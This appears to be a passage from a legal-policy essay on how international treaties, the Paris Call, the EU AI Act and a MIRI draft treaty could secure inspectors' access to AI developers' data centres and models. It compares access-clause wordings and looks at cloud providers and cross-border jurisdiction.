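OpenAI's restrictions resemble managed access in that both protect trade secrets, but OpenAI decides for itself what is too sensitive to share. At a chemical plant, the inspected state and the inspectors work out the restrictions under rules that other governments have accepted. A government that offered an inspectorate access on OpenAI's terms would struggle to argue that this was the access it had promised, unless the treaty clause was very weakly worded.

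### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to an international commitment, because heads of government signed it alongside companies on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

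Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters that urgently need "tangible and immediate results". Its wording on access is far more cautious. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". The declaration does not appoint anyone to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides. OpenAI could presumably cite its agreements with the four assessors as an existing arrangement.

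In a stronger passage, the signatories commit to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. Those words could support a duty of diligence if they were in a treaty, but here they depend on each country having standards, and they give foreign inspectors no right to visit anyone.

Whether a declaration binds the states that signed it depends on its text and the circumstances, not its title. In 1994 the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement because they recorded commitments that the governments had accepted. The Paris Call's signatories include both governments and companies, and much of it concerns frameworks that they still have to build, so a government would have a strong argument that it never meant to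 take on legal obligations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes the Call as non-binding and quotes the view of Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, that such statements do not work without regulators to follow them up.

Even if a court treated the Paris Call as binding, its sentence about evaluation would still be a commitment by developers. A developer's refusal would not show that France or Canada had broken a commitment of its own.

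### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act is binding law that applies directly to companies. Its rules on general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) cover any developer that puts one on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it.

Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate such a model either because the documents it has obtained are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require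 a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The arrangement resembles the Euratom inspections, in which the operator has its own duty to the Commission. A developer that refuses has broken European law, however hard its home state tried to make it comply. But the Commission can only put economic pressure on the developer. Article 92 does not provide for police to force entry to a building, and European police could not act against a server in California even if it did. A developer that valued its secrets more than its European customers could leave the European market.

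An EU country joining an AI inspection treaty would still lack most of the implementing legislation it needed. Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers technical access to models, while a treaty might also promise entry to data centres. Only the Commission and its experts get that access, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what they can pass on to others. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which could cover the training run that inspectors most want to check. How far that exclusion goes for the largest models is debatable, because developers must notify the Commission soon after they learn that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. A French or German government would still be wise to pass its own inspection statute.

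### What the proposed treaties promise

More ambitious proposals would put the duty on states. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed a call in September 2026 for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". They also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. But the call is not binding, and a state that agreed to explore an institution could fulfil that promise by taking part in discussions.

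The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has written *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency and ban the largest training runs. MIRI offers the text as an illustration and warns that its drafters are not well versed in international law, so the verbs may not all be considered legal choices. Still, a real negotiation might well start from drafts like this one, and the verbs differ in ways that would matter.

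Article V covers known sites. Each party "shall ensure" that every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors sits in a facility declared to the agency and is subject to the agency's monitoring. These facilities "shall be accessible to physical inspection". On the Seabed Chamber's reading of "ensure", a party would have to do its utmost but would not have to guarantee success in every case. The inspection sentence reads more like a guarantee, although it does not specify who must provide access.

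MIRI's *Article X* is much firmer on challenge inspections. Once the agency calls for an inspection, access "must be granted by the nation" that hosts the suspected site, and the deadline is 24 hours. This is an obligation of result, with no exception for constitutional rights and no fallback for a state that cannot provide access.

The draft is therefore strictest where private refusals are hardest to overcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the opposite and places its strictest obligations on access to declared plants. MIRI's choice has some justification, since a secret training run would be at a suspected site, where a weak clause would be nearly useless. But a country with American-style search rules might well fail to get a warrant in time, and would then be in breach on the second day.

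Other parts of the procedure make it harder for the state to refuse an inspection. A majority of the agency's 15-member council can approve a challenge inspection, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. While the state arranges access, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. But the inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team. A government that wanted to protect a favored domestic developer could reject one inspector after another, and this would be the state's own act even if the developer had not objected to the inspection.

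Article X does not mention warrants or inspection laws. A state that accepted a 24-hour deadline would need such powers, but would not breach the article merely by lacking them. The article does specify domestic rules on whistleblowing. Parties must prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers, and confidentiality agreements that restrict protected disclosures are void. These protections could be very useful after a refusal, because an engineer could tell the agency what had happened inside a building that its inspectors never entered.

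Article IV probably contains the draft's most practical answer to a refusal. A party must report certain medium-sized training runs before they start and "must provide" the agency's staff with supervised access to the data. If the staff do not get sufficient access, the agency may deny permission for the run. Denial affects the developer's project immediately and doesn't require a ruling on state responsibility. It is a bit like suspending a fishing vessel's authorisation after its captain refuses boarding. However, it can't help with a run that nobody reported, and the agency has to act in time, because the draft treats a run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days or extend the period.

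*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would "mandate" audits of models, information security and company governance above a threshold of computing power. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. "Mandate" suggests that states would have to ensure the audits took place, but the proposal is a set of recommendations, and a drafter would still have to decide whether states owed completed audits or only a law requiring them. Either way, the plan depends on domestic law, because a safety institute cannot pause a private company's training run unless the law obliges the company to stop. The UK institute had no such law behind it and could do little when it lost access in September.

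### The closed data centre under four clauses

A small change in a treaty's wording can decide whether a firm's refusal puts the state in breach. Suppose two states joined an AI treaty two years ago, and each was supposed to get inspectors into a data centre within 12 hours of their arrival. In both states, the developer refuses to let the inspectors in.

The first state has an inspection statute, so its officials obtain a warrant at once and police bring the inspectors in eight hours late. The other state has only a voluntary memorandum. Its minister phones the company's executives, but they still refuse, and the inspectors leave without getting in.

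| Access clause | Inspection statute, promptly used | Voluntary memorandum only |
|---|---|---|
| "shall provide access" | Breach, lasting eight hours. The state promised entry by a deadline and missed it. | Breach, continuing for as long as the state owes access and does not provide it. The lack of a law is no defence. |
| "shall take all measures necessary to ensure access" | Probably no breach. A court would probably read this as a duty of diligence, and the state had a suitable law and enforced it. | Breach, probably from before the visit. A power to compel entry was a necessary measure, and the state had time to create one. |
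| "shall make every reasonable effort" | No breach. It is hard to think of a reasonable step that the state left out. | Probably a breach. Two years was long enough to legislate, and phone calls are a small effort. |
| "shall encourage firms to grant access" | No breach. The state did more than it had promised. | No breach. The memorandum and the phone calls were both encouragement. |

The second and third clauses lead to the same results here, but they could lead to different ones if the facts were more favorable to the state with the memorandum. Suppose it had joined six months ago, had a bill before parliament, and gave the inspectors electricity and network records on the day of the refusal. It might well have made every reasonable effort. It would be harder to say that it had taken all measures necessary to ensure access, since it still lacked the one measure that would have let the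 inspectors in. A court might still excuse the delay, because diligence allows a state a reasonable time to act.

The verdicts in the middle column depend on whether officials use the statute promptly and whether it covers what the inspectors want. A power of entry would help little if the treaty provided for tests on a model but the law could not compel any engineer to run them.

The fourth clause is so weak that a state could break it only by doing nothing or by working against the inspectors. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold their newest models from the UK institute. That request would have broken even this clause if a treaty containing it had covered the institute's testing.

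MIRI's Article X belongs with the first clause, and the monitoring duty in Article V belongs with the second. The Paris Call sets a weaker standard for governments than the fourth clause does.

Negotiators who want inspections to work should probably choose the first clause for entry to declared data centres and the second for technical access. If the powerful states will accept only the fourth, it would be more honest to call the arrangement voluntary, and the effort would be better spent on persuading the companies.

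### Reaching the developer through its cloud provider

The table covers only developers that control their own data centres. Many developers instead rent computing power from a cloud provider, which owns or leases the data centre and runs the machines. The state can then regulate the provider as well, which is often more convenient than regulating the developer.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records, verify their customers' activities, and help enforce the rules. A state could require a provider to record how many chips each large customer used and for how long, keep the records for some years, and admit inspectors to its data centers. If a developer later refused to cooperate, inspectors could still enter and roughly estimate the size of the developer's training run.

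A government may have little influence over a foreign developer with no office or staff in the country, but a great deal over the provider whose buildings are there. Under the diligence standard in the Bosnian genocide case, a government that had never asked anything of the provider could not excuse itself by saying that the developer was out of reach.

The provider can usually tell that a customer used 20,000 chips for two months, but it may not know whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one for the public. Customers encrypt their data, and contracts often forbid the provider to look at it. A state that relied only on providers would therefore satisfy a modest access clause but not one that promised inspectors the training code.

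A provider can also put pressure on a developer by cutting off its computing power, and a law could require this if the developer refused an inspection. That would hurt the developer more quickly than most fines. But it would also interrupt service for hospitals or businesses that used the developer's models, so a government might hesitate to use the power, which would weaken the threat. Limiting the suspension to training would avoid most of this harm, if the provider could distinguish training from running models for users.

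Cloud providers may also refuse inspectors. Some are much larger than the developers they serve, and some build their own models. They also have other customers in the same building, so managed access would have to protect the secrets of customers with no connection to the inspection. The duty to provide access still rests with the state, because neither the cloud provider nor the developer is a party to the treaty.

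### Trained in one state, hosted in another, owned from a third

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre and then moves it to servers in Japan, where customers use it. All three countries have joined an inspection treaty. Inspectors suspect that the training run exceeded the treaty's limit, and the company refuses to help.

Which country owes inspectors access depends mainly on what they want to see. Norway has the building where the model was trained, the electricity records and perhaps some logs. Japan has the finished model. Canada has the training code, the research notes and many of the engineers who can explain them. If the treaty requires each party to provide access to sites on its territory, each country owes access to what is physically there.

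All three could do everything that wording requires and the inspectors could still fail. Norway might open the data centre on time, and the inspectors might then find that the chips have been used for other work since March. Norway would not be in breach, because it would have given the access it promised. The information the inspectors need may be in a file that the Canadian headquarters controls, on a server in a fourth country.

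Many treaties avoid part of this problem by also covering places under a state's "jurisdiction or control", as the chemical convention does. That wording could extend the duty to Canada, but it is less clear how far. Since the *Lotus* case of 1927, international courts have accepted that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, so Canadian police cannot force their way into a building in Norway. But Canada can order a Canadian company to hand over records that it controls, wherever it stores them. In American criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 already requires communications providers to produce data in their possession or control, even if they keep it abroad. An AI treaty could require every party to have a similar power.

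The company probably runs its Norwegian operations through a subsidiary. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the ICJ treated a company as having the nationality of the state where it was incorporated, even though most of its shareholders were foreign. On that approach, the subsidiary is Norwegian and its parent is Canadian. Norway can punish the subsidiary for refusing, but if headquarters made the decision, only Canada can easily act against the people responsible.

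MIRI's draft contains both approaches. The challenge inspection clause puts the duty on the nation where the site is, so inspectors know at once which government to call. The duty to report training runs covers any entity within a party's jurisdiction. Norway would have to report the run because it took place there, and Canada might have to report it too because the parent company is Canadian. Some duplication is useful because the agency would know something was wrong if the two reports disagreed.

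Each government could try to shift responsibility to the others. Norway could say that it opened the building, Japan that it never supervised the training, and Canada that the site was abroad. Each state answers for its own conduct, so Norway's failure would not excuse Canada's. But if the treaty does not make each state's obligations clear, the other parties may be unable to show that any of the three failed to meet them.

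Under the seabed convention, if a mining company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor its application and supervise it. An AI treaty could copy this by making the state with the data centre responsible for entry and access to the running model, and the owner's home state responsible for records and staff. Each duty would fall on the government most able to enforce it.

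This works only among parties, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it (Vienna Convention, Article 34). If Norway stayed out, inspectors would have no right to enter the building, and Canada could offer only what it could get from the parent company. If Canada stayed out, Norway and Japan would still owe access to the building and the model, but the company could keep the most useful records in Canada. A developer that expected to refuse inspections would have good reason to place its buildings or records in states outside the treaty.

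The parties could make it less attractive by refusing to host models unless the developer had first deposited its training records with one of them. In the example, Japan could insist on this before the model went on sale there, and it would not matter to Japan's customers where the training had taken place. But copies of a model can be much harder to control than its sale. Once the company had put the model on servers in a dozen countries, or released it for anyone to download, inspectors with access to the Japanese servers would learn what the model could do, but probably not how much computing power was used to make it.
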